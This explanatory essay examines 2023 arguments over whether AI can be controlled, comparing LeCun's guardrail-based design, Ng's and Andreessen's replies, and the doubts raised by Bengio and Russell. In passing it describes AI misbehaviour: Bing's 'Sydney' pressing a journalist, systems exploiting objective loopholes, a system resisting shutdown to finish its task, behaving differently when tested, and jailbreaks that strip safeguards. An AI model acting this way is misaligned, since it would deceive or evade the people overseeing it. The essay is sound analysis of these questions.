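# The argument that AI can be engineered to be safe: replies to the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement, and how their claims fared

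## The two 2023 documents, and why their signers doubted that AI could be controlled

The controllability argument is that AI systems are tools people can design, test, correct and switch off, so there are no good grounds for halting their development or warning of human extinction. Its best-known advocates in 2023 were Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta and one of three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning; Andrew Ng, co-founder of the research team Google Brain and founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI; and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

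The replies answered two public documents. The pause letter of March 2023, signed by researchers and executives, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The extinction statement of May 2023, signed by a partly overlapping group, ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both appeared within seven months of the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The signers claimed less than some of their critics supposed.

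### What the signers asked for

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter as *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a think tank whose co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn of Skype, as Fortune (2023) noted. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Everyone else first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign it.

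The letter's page is dated 22 March 2023, but Bengio signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The press reported the letter that day with about 1,100 names attached, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By August 2026 the count had reached 31,810. Somebody had shared the letter on social media before its release, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The institute later vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

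The signers wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered every important laboratory, and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree quickly. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for machine-made content and legal liability for harm, among other things. They did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw existing products. They did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", but the institute later suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a workable stand-in.

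The signers of the pause letter wrote that laboratories were racing to build systems that no one, not even their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Critics who argued that AI can be controlled responded to this phrase more than to any other in the letter.

The extinction statement is far shorter, a single sentence of 22 words. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023 as the *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed at release, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Geoffrey Hinton, the third of the Turing winners, headed the list with Bengio, and Russell signed as well. So did the chief executives of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of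 OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and no leader from Meta had signed, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). LeCun did not sign either (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

DW also observed that the sentence leaves out how AI might cause extinction, how severe the danger is, what to do about it and who should do it. According to the center's preamble, the statement was kept short because people found it hard to voice worries about the most severe risks, and a short text would let them see how many others shared those worries. Fortune (2023), in a commentary published the same day, suspected that Altman and Amodei had signed because the sentence bound them to nothing. The sentence ranks priorities, which events can hardly confirm or refute,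 so a critic has to go to the reasons that signers gave elsewhere. Bengio and Russell gave theirs at length, mostly in testimony to the United States Senate.

### How a language model comes about

Their reasons depend on how companies make these systems. Most of what follows comes from Stuart Russell, who explained the process to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

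A language model estimates how likely one sequence of words is compared with another. For example, "birthday" is far more likely than "under" to follow "happy". A crude model, built by counting pairs of words in a body of text, generates sentences that barely resemble English. A model that uses the three preceding words produces reasonably grammatical text that wanders from topic to topic. A large language model (LLM) uses far more preceding words, and its output stays coherent over whole pages. Russell put the number at 3,000 for the ChatGPT of the time.

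No one could count sequences that long, so engineers use a neural network, an enormous calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Russell said ChatGPT had 175 billion of them. The training program runs a stretch of text through the network, compares the network's prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over several hundred billion words. A calculation determines the direction of each adjustment, and chance affects only which text comes next, though Russell calls the adjustments random. No one writes rules for grammar, arithmetic or tact. The finished model composes an answer by producing a word, adding it to the text so far and predicting again, a method called autoregressive generation.

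A model fresh from this process continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so two more phases train it to answer. In supervised fine-tuning, paid people work in pairs to write thousands of conversations, one playing the user and the other a polite and helpful machine, and engineers train the model on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several possible answers to the same question. Engineers use the rankings to produce a formula that scores new answers, then train the model further towards answers with high scores. That score is the objective of the phase, meaning the quantity that training maximises. Russell told the senators that the method reduces racist remarks, advice on suicide and help with bioweapons, "although not to zero".

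Ng agreed about what the training did but gave it the opposite emphasis. In a conversation with LeCun that April, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he called the move from raw models to instruction-tuned ones "real progress" and said it had made output much less toxic, though still far from perfect.

The system described so far is a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps. A second program treats the model's text as commands, carries them out (by running code, say, or opening a website), feeds the result back to the model as new text, and repeats the cycle. The usual example in 2023 was Auto-GPT, a project that made GPT-4 carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for a human. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, given to the same subcommittee on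 the same day as Russell's, stressed how easy it was to turn a chatbot into an agent. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may already have acted on it by sending an email or making a purchase.

### The case for doubt

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, written for a Senate forum on extreme risks from AI five months later, Russell (2023) said that for most of its history AI had resembled aeronautics or nuclear engineering. Researchers broke intelligence into parts, understood each part mathematically and assembled the parts into a system, and they could usually tell beforehand whether a change would improve it. Deep learning replaced this approach with end-to-end training. Anyone who has the finished network can read every number in it, but hardly anyone can explain how those numbers produce its behavior.

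People who argue that AI can be controlled reason from the record of engineering that because people made aircraft safe, they can make AI safe too. Russell accepted that record but denied that it justifies the same confidence in trained networks, because engineers do not understand the parts of a network as they do the parts of an aircraft.

His best evidence came from the board game Go. Some programs are rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, yet research in his group showed that an average player can beat them with an unusual but legal style that would give a human opponent no difficulty. Nobody could have inferred this weakness from the ratings. The result is excellent evidence that nobody can predict these systems, but much weaker evidence that nobody can control them, because it showed that the programs were less capable than people had thought.

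The argument about control is that people write with aims in mind, such as persuading a reader or selling a product, and a network that imitates their writing may pick up those aims along with the vocabulary. Russell suggested that such aims could lie dormant until something in a conversation activated them. His example was "Sydney", a version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which wrote page after page declaring its love for the journalist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife, while Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five prompts.

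The story is vivid, but it is weak evidence. A program that was merely continuing a romantic melodrama would have produced the same text, and a defender of controllability can point to Microsoft's limit as a case of a fault being found in use and then contained. Russell claimed only ignorance. He had told CNN (2023) in May, "We don't know if they reason", and added that nobody knew whether the models had learned internal goals either. That uncertainty is a fair reason for caution about a system that acts in the world, but it is no reason to believe that the system has any particular goal.

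Bengio came at the matter from the other side and asked what happens when people do choose the goal. He compared it to writing a contract. Company A cannot list every circumstance in which Company B will have to act, so B can satisfy the letter of the contract and defeat its purpose. B may understand the purpose perfectly well, too, and still prefer the loophole. That last step carries the weight, because it blocks the natural reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would grasp what its makers meant. Grasping it and acting on it are separate things. One can close loopholes as they appear, and for a weak system that is a sensible routine. Bengio's fear was that people tend to find loopholes only after something has exploited them, and that with a powerful enough system the first exploit could be beyond repair. (He also thought that a system might resist being switched off because it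 could not otherwise finish its task, a step that Andreessen and LeCun rejected outright.)

In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for the December forum, Bengio (2023) added that nobody could verify which goals a model had acquired from training with rewards and penalties. He cited two findings about safeguards that others could check. Researchers had discovered a string of characters that, typed before a request, made ChatGPT answer questions it normally refused. With little effort and a few hundred dollars, others had stripped the protections from Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Both cases involve people defeating a safeguard, so they are better evidence of misuse than of machines escaping their makers' control, but they make it hard to regard RLHF as a secure limit. Russell, describing such methods in terms of nuclear power, said that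 they "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

The signers' last reason was competition between companies. Even if AI is ordinary engineering, it needs time for testing, and competition shortens that time. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, which explains why he signed the pause letter, Bengio wrote that less cautious firms had gained an advantage since ChatGPT because they could get ahead by reducing "prudence and ethical oversight". The Future of Life Institute believed that the laboratories would welcome a pause but kept going because they feared their competitors. Bengio later warned that a developer might earn too much from a dangerous system to want to turn it off, so he proposed an off switch that a regulator could trigger. This argument doesn't depend on any theory about machine goals, so someone who rejects all of Russell's and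 Bengio's other arguments could still accept it.

Russell and Bengio wanted to put the burden of proof on AI developers, who would have to show that a system was safe before selling it, as drug makers must. Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a safety test that would catch all the dangerous systems and no others. He therefore proposed starting with a ban on a few behaviours, such as a program copying itself or breaking into other computers. LeCun argued instead from the history of technology, in which early cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and people added protections as the harm became clear. That history is the right guide if humanity could recover from the first serious failure of a very capable system, and the two sides disagreed about whether it could.

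Neither Bengio nor Russell said that the systems of 2023 were about to take over. Bengio wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim GPT-4 would become autonomous, and that the letter made no such claim. He also conceded that confidence in a danger is limited when nobody has reproduced it in a laboratory. Russell, in a passage LeCun could have agreed with, doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce machines with general human abilities, and he listed missing pieces, including a consistent internal model of the world and the ability to plan over long periods.

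### The replies of 2023

Not everyone who objected to the two documents thought AI could be controlled, and three of the objections could be right even if it can't be. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Goudarzi quotes, said that talk of monsters distracts the public from existing harms, such as data theft and the scaling of biases. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, granted that rogue AI might have become more likely, but argued that the greater danger was the people who hold the technology and use it to gather power. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google whom ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) listed among the pause's opponents, objected that a pause would benefit rivals, above all China.

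The main statements of the controllability argument itself came in this order:

- 7 April 2023: LeCun and Ng held the online conversation already mentioned, which the organisers had announced as *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). LeCun predicted that new designs would make future systems much more controllable. Ng saw no realistic risk of "AI escape", his phrase for AI that gets free and outwits everyone who tries to stop it.
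- The following week: Ng (2023), in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, called the letter's premises sensationalistic and unrealistic.
- 6 June: Andreessen published an essay of nearly 7,000 words, as Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, reported that day. In the passage that AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) reprints, he called the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity "a profound category error", since AI is code that people build, own and control.
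- Early June: Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk?*, replied to the extinction statement. He could not see how AI would cause extinction, and he promised to consult people who thought it could.
- Late October: having consulted them, Ng, in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, concluded that the extinction claims would themselves do serious harm, partly by scaring young people away from the field.
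- 6 December: Ng took part in the Senate forum for which Bengio and Russell wrote their statements. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, compared AI to electricity and spoke of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe".

### Forecasts, arguments and verdicts

These replies include both forecasts and arguments. Ng made a forecast in April 2023 when he said that general human-level AI might be 30 to 50 years away, and it can be checked against what happens. LeCun also argued that people smart enough to build a superintelligent machine would surely be smart enough to give it good objectives. That claim has no date, and no single event would settle it. It depends on whether the first ability brings the second with it, and Bengio's contract is meant to show that it does not. Events can affect such an argument only by making one of its premises more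 or less believable.

Each factual claim gets one of three verdicts. A claim held up if events matched it and failed if events contradicted it. It is undecided if its date has not arrived, its condition has not been met, or the evidence could support either verdict. The verdict applies to what a person claimed in 2023, regardless of what that person says now.

The rule is lopsided for one common kind of claim, the forecast that something will not happen for decades. Such a forecast can fail at any time in that period but cannot be confirmed until the period ends, even if it is right. The verdict also depends on how a claim is worded. A program that gets out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which engineers test it, has done something its makers meant to prevent. But if they then shut it down, it has not escaped in Ng's sense, because he meant AI that defeats the people trying to stop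 it.

The forecasts and arguments also depend on each other, most of all in LeCun's case. He argued that machines that did not yet exist could be controlled, and said openly that they would not work like ChatGPT. His argument could be sound for those machines and still give no reason to think that the ones companies went on to build could be controlled.

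## Yann LeCun's case: build the objectives and limits into the machine

In his conversation with Ng on 7 April 2023, LeCun agreed that the chatbots of the day were hard to control, often wrong and sometimes toxic, and he called the people who worried about this reasonable. But he said they showed "a bit of a lack of imagination", according to VentureBeat, because future systems would not share the "same blueprint" as ChatGPT and GPT-4, and new ideas would make them "much more controllable". People would then have to choose objectives for those systems that fit human values. LeCun thought it very improbable that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be clever enough to give it good objectives.

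LeCun's case depends on both the machine's design and the people who make it, and either can fail without the other. Even if a machine is designed to have objectives built in, people may give it the wrong ones.

### Why he gave up on language models

LeCun traced the trouble to autoregressive generation, in which nothing ever compares the whole answer with a goal. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a lecture at MIT that July, put the complaint as a formula. Let e be the probability that any one word takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n words is correct is

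P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each word a model writes has a 1 per cent chance of making its answer wrong, a 100-word answer has a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and a 500-word answer less than 1 per cent. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that nobody could fix them without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula holds only if every word carries the same risk of error and the model can't correct earlier mistakes. It describes one way long answers could go wrong, but how often they do has to be measured.

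His other complaint, which Bengio and Russell shared, was that good behaviour produced by fine-tuning may not carry over to untested situations. This complaint doesn't depend on the formula. LeCun and the signers therefore agreed, more than their public quarrel suggested, that the existing method of control was poor. Because of this, the signers wanted to stop building bigger models of that kind, while LeCun wanted to build a different kind of system.

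### The design

Nine months before the pause letter, LeCun (2022) sketched the alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which describes a machine that predicts the consequences of its actions before taking them. He called the text a position paper and said that other people had already thought of almost all the ideas in it.

Four of the parts do the planning. A perception module turns the signals from cameras and other sensors into a compact description of the current situation, which LeCun calls a state. A world model predicts the next state from the present one and a proposed action. A cost module assigns each state a number, and a higher number means a worse state. An actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for one with a low total cost. (There is also a short-term memory, and a configurator that sets up the other modules for the task in hand.)

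Suppose the machine is in state s₀. The actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts state s₁ from s₀ and the first action, then s₂ from s₁ and the second action, and so on to the end of the plan. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states. The actor changes the plan to lower the total, and the cycle repeats until the total stops falling. The machine then performs only the first action or the first few, observes the world again and makes a new plan. Control engineers call this model-predictive control and have used such predictive models since the 1950s. In LeCun's version, the machine learns the world model from data, whereas engineers used to write the equations by hand.

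The cost module has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and a learned part, the critic. The intrinsic cost holds the basic drives. LeCun's examples for a robot include costs for dangerous heat and a low battery, and a reward for seeing joy in nearby humans. The critic estimates the future intrinsic cost, so the machine doesn't have to simulate the distant future. LeCun insisted that the intrinsic cost be immutable, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

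In 2022 he mentioned "safety guardrails" while discussing the configurator. By the MIT lecture a year later they had a box of their own in his main diagram, where he defined the guardrail objective as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planning rule in that diagram is to choose the sequence of actions a that makes the following sum as small as possible:

J(a) = T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

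T is the task cost, which measures how far the final predicted state falls short of the goal. G is the sum of all the guardrail costs. LeCun applies G to every predicted state so that a plan can't score well if it passes through harmful states to reach the goal.

He wanted to run chatbots on the same principle. The system would first search for a representation of a whole answer that scored well on the task and on guardrails for factuality and toxicity, and a language model would only turn the result into words. In the MIT slides, he wrote that there was "No need for RLHF fine-tuning" and that guardrail objectives could make such systems safe. LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard version of the lecture given by March 2024, strengthened this to safe "by construction". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasted safety by design with the fine-tuning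 that LLMs depend on. LeCun (2026), *World Models*, a lecture for Brown University, presented the scheme again and described the complete architecture as a "long-term vision".

A machine safe "by construction" would not choose a plan that does a particular harm, provided that its world model predicts correctly, its guardrails cover that harm and carry enough weight, and its search finds an acceptable plan. Each of these conditions needs checking, but no one can promise even this much for a language model. An engineer could point to the term in the sum meant to prevent an outcome, whereas in a language model the corresponding tendency is spread over billions of parameters.

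### A worked example

Suppose a hospital robot has to carry a drug from the pharmacy to a ward. The task cost is the number of minutes the delivery takes. The guardrail adds 100 if the plan leads to the robot hitting a person. The actor has found three plans. The world model correctly predicts that under plan A, a patient will step out of a side room into the robot's path.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
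| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: main corridor at full speed | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| B: main corridor at walking pace, stopping for people | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C: the long way round by the service lift | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If time were the only criterion, the robot would choose plan A. With the guardrail, plan A ranks last and the robot follows plan B. The robot didn't have to be trained on examples of collisions with patients and penalized for them. The guardrail also hasn't made the robot too cautious to be useful, since plan C also ranks below plan B.

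Now suppose the world model wrongly predicts that the patient will stay in her doorway, because it learned from recordings in which few people used walking frames. The guardrail still adds 100 for any predicted collision, but the model predicts none, so Plan A scores 2. The robot chooses Plan A and hits the patient.

LeCun knew about this problem, and in the 2022 paper he listed reasons why predictions go wrong, including chaotic events, sensors that miss part of the scene and too little training data. Both versions of *Objective-Driven AI* list planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem. His partial answer is to have the world model predict several possible outcomes, and to plan for either the average or the worst of them.

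Whether the robot plans for the average or the worst outcome can change which plan it picks. Suppose the model gives a probability p that the patient steps out. Plan A's average score is then 2 + 100p, which is lower than plan B's 5 whenever p is below 3 per cent. A robot that minimises the average score will therefore accept a 2 per cent chance of hitting somebody to save three minutes. If engineers raise the penalty from 100 to 1,000, it will accept only risks below 0.3 per cent. Planning for the worst case rules out plan A, but it may also rule out plan B, because somebody could trip over a slow robot. If every conceivable accident counts, the robot never leaves the pharmacy. Neither method helps if the model's possible outcomes don't include the patient stepping into the corridor.

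Searching through more plans can make matters worse. The example has three plans, but a real planner may compare thousands and keep the one with the lowest predicted cost. If the model underestimates a plan's harm, that plan's predicted cost is too low, so the search tends to favor such plans.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea, though not LeCun's own design, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They used language models both to propose actions and to forecast their consequences. In one arrangement, a gate sent an action back for revision if the forecast showed a violation. On digital office tasks, the gate raised the safety scores of all four models tested. In simulated household chores, the share of tasks confirmed as safely completed rose sharply for one model and fell for the other three, in two cases only slightly. Forecasts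 of danger were much less reliable further ahead. Some of the safety gains persisted even after the researchers corrupted the forecasts, so foresight can't explain all of them. LeCun would say that a language model is the wrong tool for predicting the physical world, and he may be right, but the experiment still shows that checking an action's predicted consequences beforehand doesn't reliably make it safe.

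Perfect prediction would not be enough either. Suppose the corridor is clear of people, but a patient's oxygen tube lies across the floor. The robot will tear the tube loose at full speed, while at walking pace it can steer around it. The world model predicts both outcomes exactly. However, the engineers wrote a guardrail about hitting people and none about tubes, so plan A again scores 2 and the robot chooses it.

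*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a system is safe. *SafePred* (2026), which presents a predictive guardrail for agents that operate computers, reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes the guardrail's failures to the limits of the guardrail's reasoning and of its human-written safety policy.

The system could also leave out the tube earlier in the process. LeCun's world model predicts an abstract summary of the world that omits details it has learned to treat as irrelevant or unpredictable. He reasonably counts this as a strength, because a robot can't predict every speck of dust. But the guardrails work on the same summary, so if training has removed the tube from it, a guardrail about tubes can't work, even if an engineer wrote it by hand and locked it.

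### Two ways round a fixed guardrail

The 2022 paper contains two features that weaken the guarantee even when the predictions and the guardrails are good.

One danger is that the configurator could weaken the guardrails. LeCun computes the intrinsic cost as a weighted sum of separate terms. The terms are immutable, but the configurator sets their weights so that the machine can concentrate on different things at different times. If it reduced the weight on collisions to 0.02, plan A's cost would be 2 + 2 = 4, lower than plan B's. LeCun saw this danger and preferred simple weighting for the intrinsic cost because anything more elaborate might make the basic drives, including the guardrails, hard to control. Yet he also called the configurator the "most mysterious" module and left open how it would learn its job. An engineer could, and presumably should, exempt the guardrails from reweighting.

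The other is speed. Planning is slow, so LeCun let the machine train a quick reactive policy to imitate its own best plans. The machine then goes straight from what it perceives to an action, without using the world model or the cost module. The good behaviour of a practised skill therefore depends on how well a trained network generalises, which is the situation LeCun wanted to avoid. Engineers could check each quick action against the guardrails before the machine carries it out, but this would lose some of the speed.

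Because of these two problems, "by construction" describes an aim for the finished machine that the 2022 design doesn't yet achieve. Neither problem is fatal to the design, which is a sketch that LeCun expected to take many years to work out.

### Seat belts before the car

In the April conversation, LeCun also argued that it is premature to discuss how to make a system with human intelligence safe until somebody has a blueprint for one that has at least a chance of reaching it. He compared this to trying to design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist, or safe jet engines before the invention of the aeroplane.

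This argument has some merit, because whether a protection works depends on the details of the mechanism it is built into. LeCun's guardrails would not work in a system without a planner, and much of what engineers have learned about RLHF might not apply to the system he proposes. A committee that spent six months in 2023 writing detailed rules for a machine of unknown design would have had to guess which protections would work.

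LeCun maintained that people could not usefully discuss the safety of unbuilt machines, but also that those machines would be much more controllable. If it is too early to design the protections, it is also too early to be confident that they will work. LeCun had himself sketched one protection, an immutable cost module, before the machine it was meant for existed. He could fairly answer that a rough sketch justifies tentative optimism, but that is a weak basis for dismissing other people's tentative pessimism.

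The argument also doesn't address much of what the signers asked for. They wanted to pause work on systems somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, and companies already had a design for those and were building from it. To show that a pause was unnecessary, LeCun needed to show instead that the next few language models would be too limited to do great harm. He believed this too, but his seat belt analogy doesn't show that it's true.

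### From building to specifying

LeCun's remaining argument is that people who can build a superintelligent machine should also be able to give it good objectives. This is attractive because choosing the objectives is part of building the machine. A planner with bad objectives does the wrong thing, and its makers will normally notice this in weak versions long before they have a strong one. They would also find such a planner hard to sell.

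The objection is that building capability and specifying goals are different skills, and that engineers get much better feedback on the first. A world model can compare its predictions with what happens next and correct its errors, millions of times over, without anyone telling it the answer. Recordings of the world don't show in the same way what the guardrails should have been, so more data and computing power can improve the model's predictions without adding a missing item, such as oxygen tubes, to the list of forbidden harms.

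LeCun's own work reflects the difference. More than half the body of the 2022 paper concerns the world model, as *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, an online commentary on it, observes. He suggested drives such as curiosity and empathy without working out a formula for any of them, and when he listed what was missing from the proposal he discussed the configurator, the memory and the search method, but not the problem of writing the intrinsic cost. (His later slides do list the learning of cost modules as an open problem. The idea there is to give a low cost to behaviour that people actually show. It might fill many gaps, but a cost that a machine learns from examples has the weakness of any other trained component: it may not cover the case that nobody demonstrated.)

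The language models of 2023 are an awkward case for LeCun too. Their makers were clever enough to build them, but LeCun himself said that nobody could make them factual, non-toxic or controllable. He would reply, reasonably, that the fault lay in an architecture with no proper place for objectives. But his argument then requires the builders of the first superintelligent machine to be clever and also to choose an architecture like his. Clever builders might choose a different one, particularly if it reaches the market sooner.

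### Guardrails as laws

LeCun wrote in his slides that the alignment problem would be solved "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems"; he did not claim that anyone would write the perfect objective at the first attempt. He added that people already had long experience of designing objectives for human and superhuman entities: "It's called law making." The superhuman entities are presumably organisations such as companies, which can do things no single person can.

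This is the best part of his case. Legislators never foresee everything, but societies manage because they can amend the law. A guardrail that is a separate term is far easier to amend than a behavior spread through a network. After the accident with the oxygen tube, the hospital's engineers would add a term for tubes, test it on recordings of the corridor and install it in every robot. They might not have to retrain anything if the machine's summary of the world still included the tubes.

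The word "immutable" complicates the comparison with law. Laws can be amended, but in 2022 LeCun ruled out any change to the intrinsic cost, whether by learning or by outside modification. The sensible reading is that the guardrails stay fixed while a machine is running and that its makers revise them between versions. Somebody must then have the authority to revise them, and the machine must not have it.

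Laws also have support that guardrails would lack. Most people wouldn't tear out a patient's oxygen tube even if no law forbade it, because they understand what hospitals are for and care about the patient. Judges can consider what a law was meant to achieve. LeCun's planner considers only the terms written into its objective, so those terms must prevent the harms that decency and judgment prevent among people. Companies are a less reassuring precedent than he supposed, because they employ skilled people to find loopholes in the law. Bengio drew his comparison with contracts from the same experience.

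The main problem is that the objectives and limits are amended after they fail, which was Bengio's worry about loopholes. This method works if the early failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from, and if a machine that behaves well in a sandbox behaves the same way outside it. LeCun expected these conditions to hold because he expected gradual progress, with machines as clever as a cat or a dog arriving before any as clever as a person. Somebody who expects a sudden jump in ability, or a machine that can tell a test from actual use, has no reason to trust the method.

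LeCun wanted the basic AI platforms to be open to everyone, with shared guardrails, but a hostile user could easily remove the guardrails from an open platform. His answer was that the "Good Guys' AI police" would take down the resulting machines. So for misuse, at least, he relied on the defenders having better machines than the attackers, rather than on guardrails inside the machine.

LeCun's critics also have to compare his design with the alternatives. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a partial defence named after the design's layered world model, concedes that the design is not provably safe but points out that RLHF isn't either. A planner with explicit limits may well be the better of these two imperfect methods to develop. But LeCun offered his design as a reason not to worry, so it has to be safe enough in itself.

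## Marc Andreessen's case, shared by LeCun: software has no wish to dominate

LeCun thought his planned machine would be safe because people would choose its objectives well, whereas Andreessen denied that software has goals of any kind. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) answers five fears in turn: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality and help bad people do bad things. Andreessen's charge of a "category error" applies only to the fear that AI itself will decide to kill. He treated people's use of AI to do harm as a separate problem.

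### The argument in steps

Andreessen wrote a polemic and left some of his reasoning unstated. With the gaps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI is mathematics and code running on computers. It takes input and produces output, like any other program.
2. People build, own, use and control it.
3. Animals and humans have wants because billions of years of evolution primed them to fight for survival.
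4. AI has no such history and is not alive.
5. So AI has no wants and no goals.
6. Nothing can decide to kill without a motive.
7. So AI will not decide to kill humanity.

A category error is the mistake of giving a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, as when someone asks what the number seven weighs. Andreessen wrote that AI will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". If he is right, there is no point in estimating the probability that AI will turn on people, because the question makes no sense.

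The fact that AI is code is weak evidence that it is safe, because the programs that add up restaurant bills and the programs that land aircraft are also code. Andreessen also can't assume that people control AI, because the signers of the pause letter doubted exactly that. In a reply to the essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl power station did not want it to melt down. People owned and ran that reactor, and they lost control of it even though it had no motive. The example shows that ownership doesn't guarantee control, but it is a weaker guide to AI, because a reactor doesn't look for ways around its containment wall, and Patel was worried about something "potentially more powerful than any human".

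The argument therefore rests mostly on the step from "evolution gave animals their wants" to "nothing else can have goals". A chess program is a counterexample. It has never been alive and presumably feels nothing, but it picks moves that lead towards checkmate, and if its opponent blocks one route it finds another. Asking what it is trying to achieve helps to predict its next move. It has a goal in the behavioural sense that it tends to choose whatever actions lead to a certain outcome, and chooses different ones when circumstances change. A toaster has no such goal, since it heats for two minutes whether or not there is bread in it.

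Andreessen may well be right that software has no felt desires. But the people he was answering needed only goals in the behavioural sense.

Andreessen uses words in this looser way in his own essay, where he promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate". The critic Alan Jacobs, in his annotations to the essay, called this a bait and switch, because Andreessen gives AI human virtues when describing its benefits but treats it as mere code when describing its risks. More charitably, Andreessen may mean that the tutor will behave as a compassionate person would, whatever it feels. That seems a sensible way to use the word, but by the same standard an AI has goals if it behaves as though it does.

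A milder version of Andreessen's claim is that nobody had shown that the language models of 2023 pursued anything. Fortune (2023) reported an interview in which he called AI a "technical development" that responds to prompts. This describes a chatbot fairly well, but an agent less well, because one prompt can set off a long series of actions. LeCun had given a better reason for the milder version four years earlier. Engineers train a system in advance to optimise an objective, he said, and the finished system then carries out its task without referring to that objective, so it cannot devise new strategies for achieving it. A finished language model does not act to make its predictions come true. This is a respectable empirical claim about a particular kind of software, but it could stop being true when engineers build another kind, so it does not establish a category error.

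Andreessen still held his view two years later. In the podcast episode *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), he again argued that AI is best understood as code.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

LeCun had made what sounds like the same argument with Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published by Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that people expect a clever machine to seize power because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two happened to evolve together in our primate ancestors, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain social rank and so have offspring. LeCun and Zador defined intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. They argued that it doesn't supply the goal and no more creates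 a drive to dominate than horns do.

They supported this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Males of both species fight over access to females, so the two authors suggested that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They concluded that because AI systems never went through natural selection, these systems have no survival instinct and will serve "whatever goals we set".

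Those last words separate them from Andreessen. He argued that AI is harmless because it has no goals, whereas LeCun and Zador accepted that it would have goals but argued that people would supply them, without adding a lust for power. LeCun's own design consists largely of a cost module and a planner that minimises the cost, so he could hardly have agreed with Andreessen that AI has no goals. Evidence that a machine had goals would refute Andreessen's argument but not LeCun's.

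The animals do show that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. An intelligent machine without that drive is therefore possible, and engineers will presumably try to build one. But the absence of the drive protects others less than LeCun and Zador supposed. People have cleared much of the orangutans' forest for timber and palm oil, and hardly any of them did it out of a wish to dominate orangutans.

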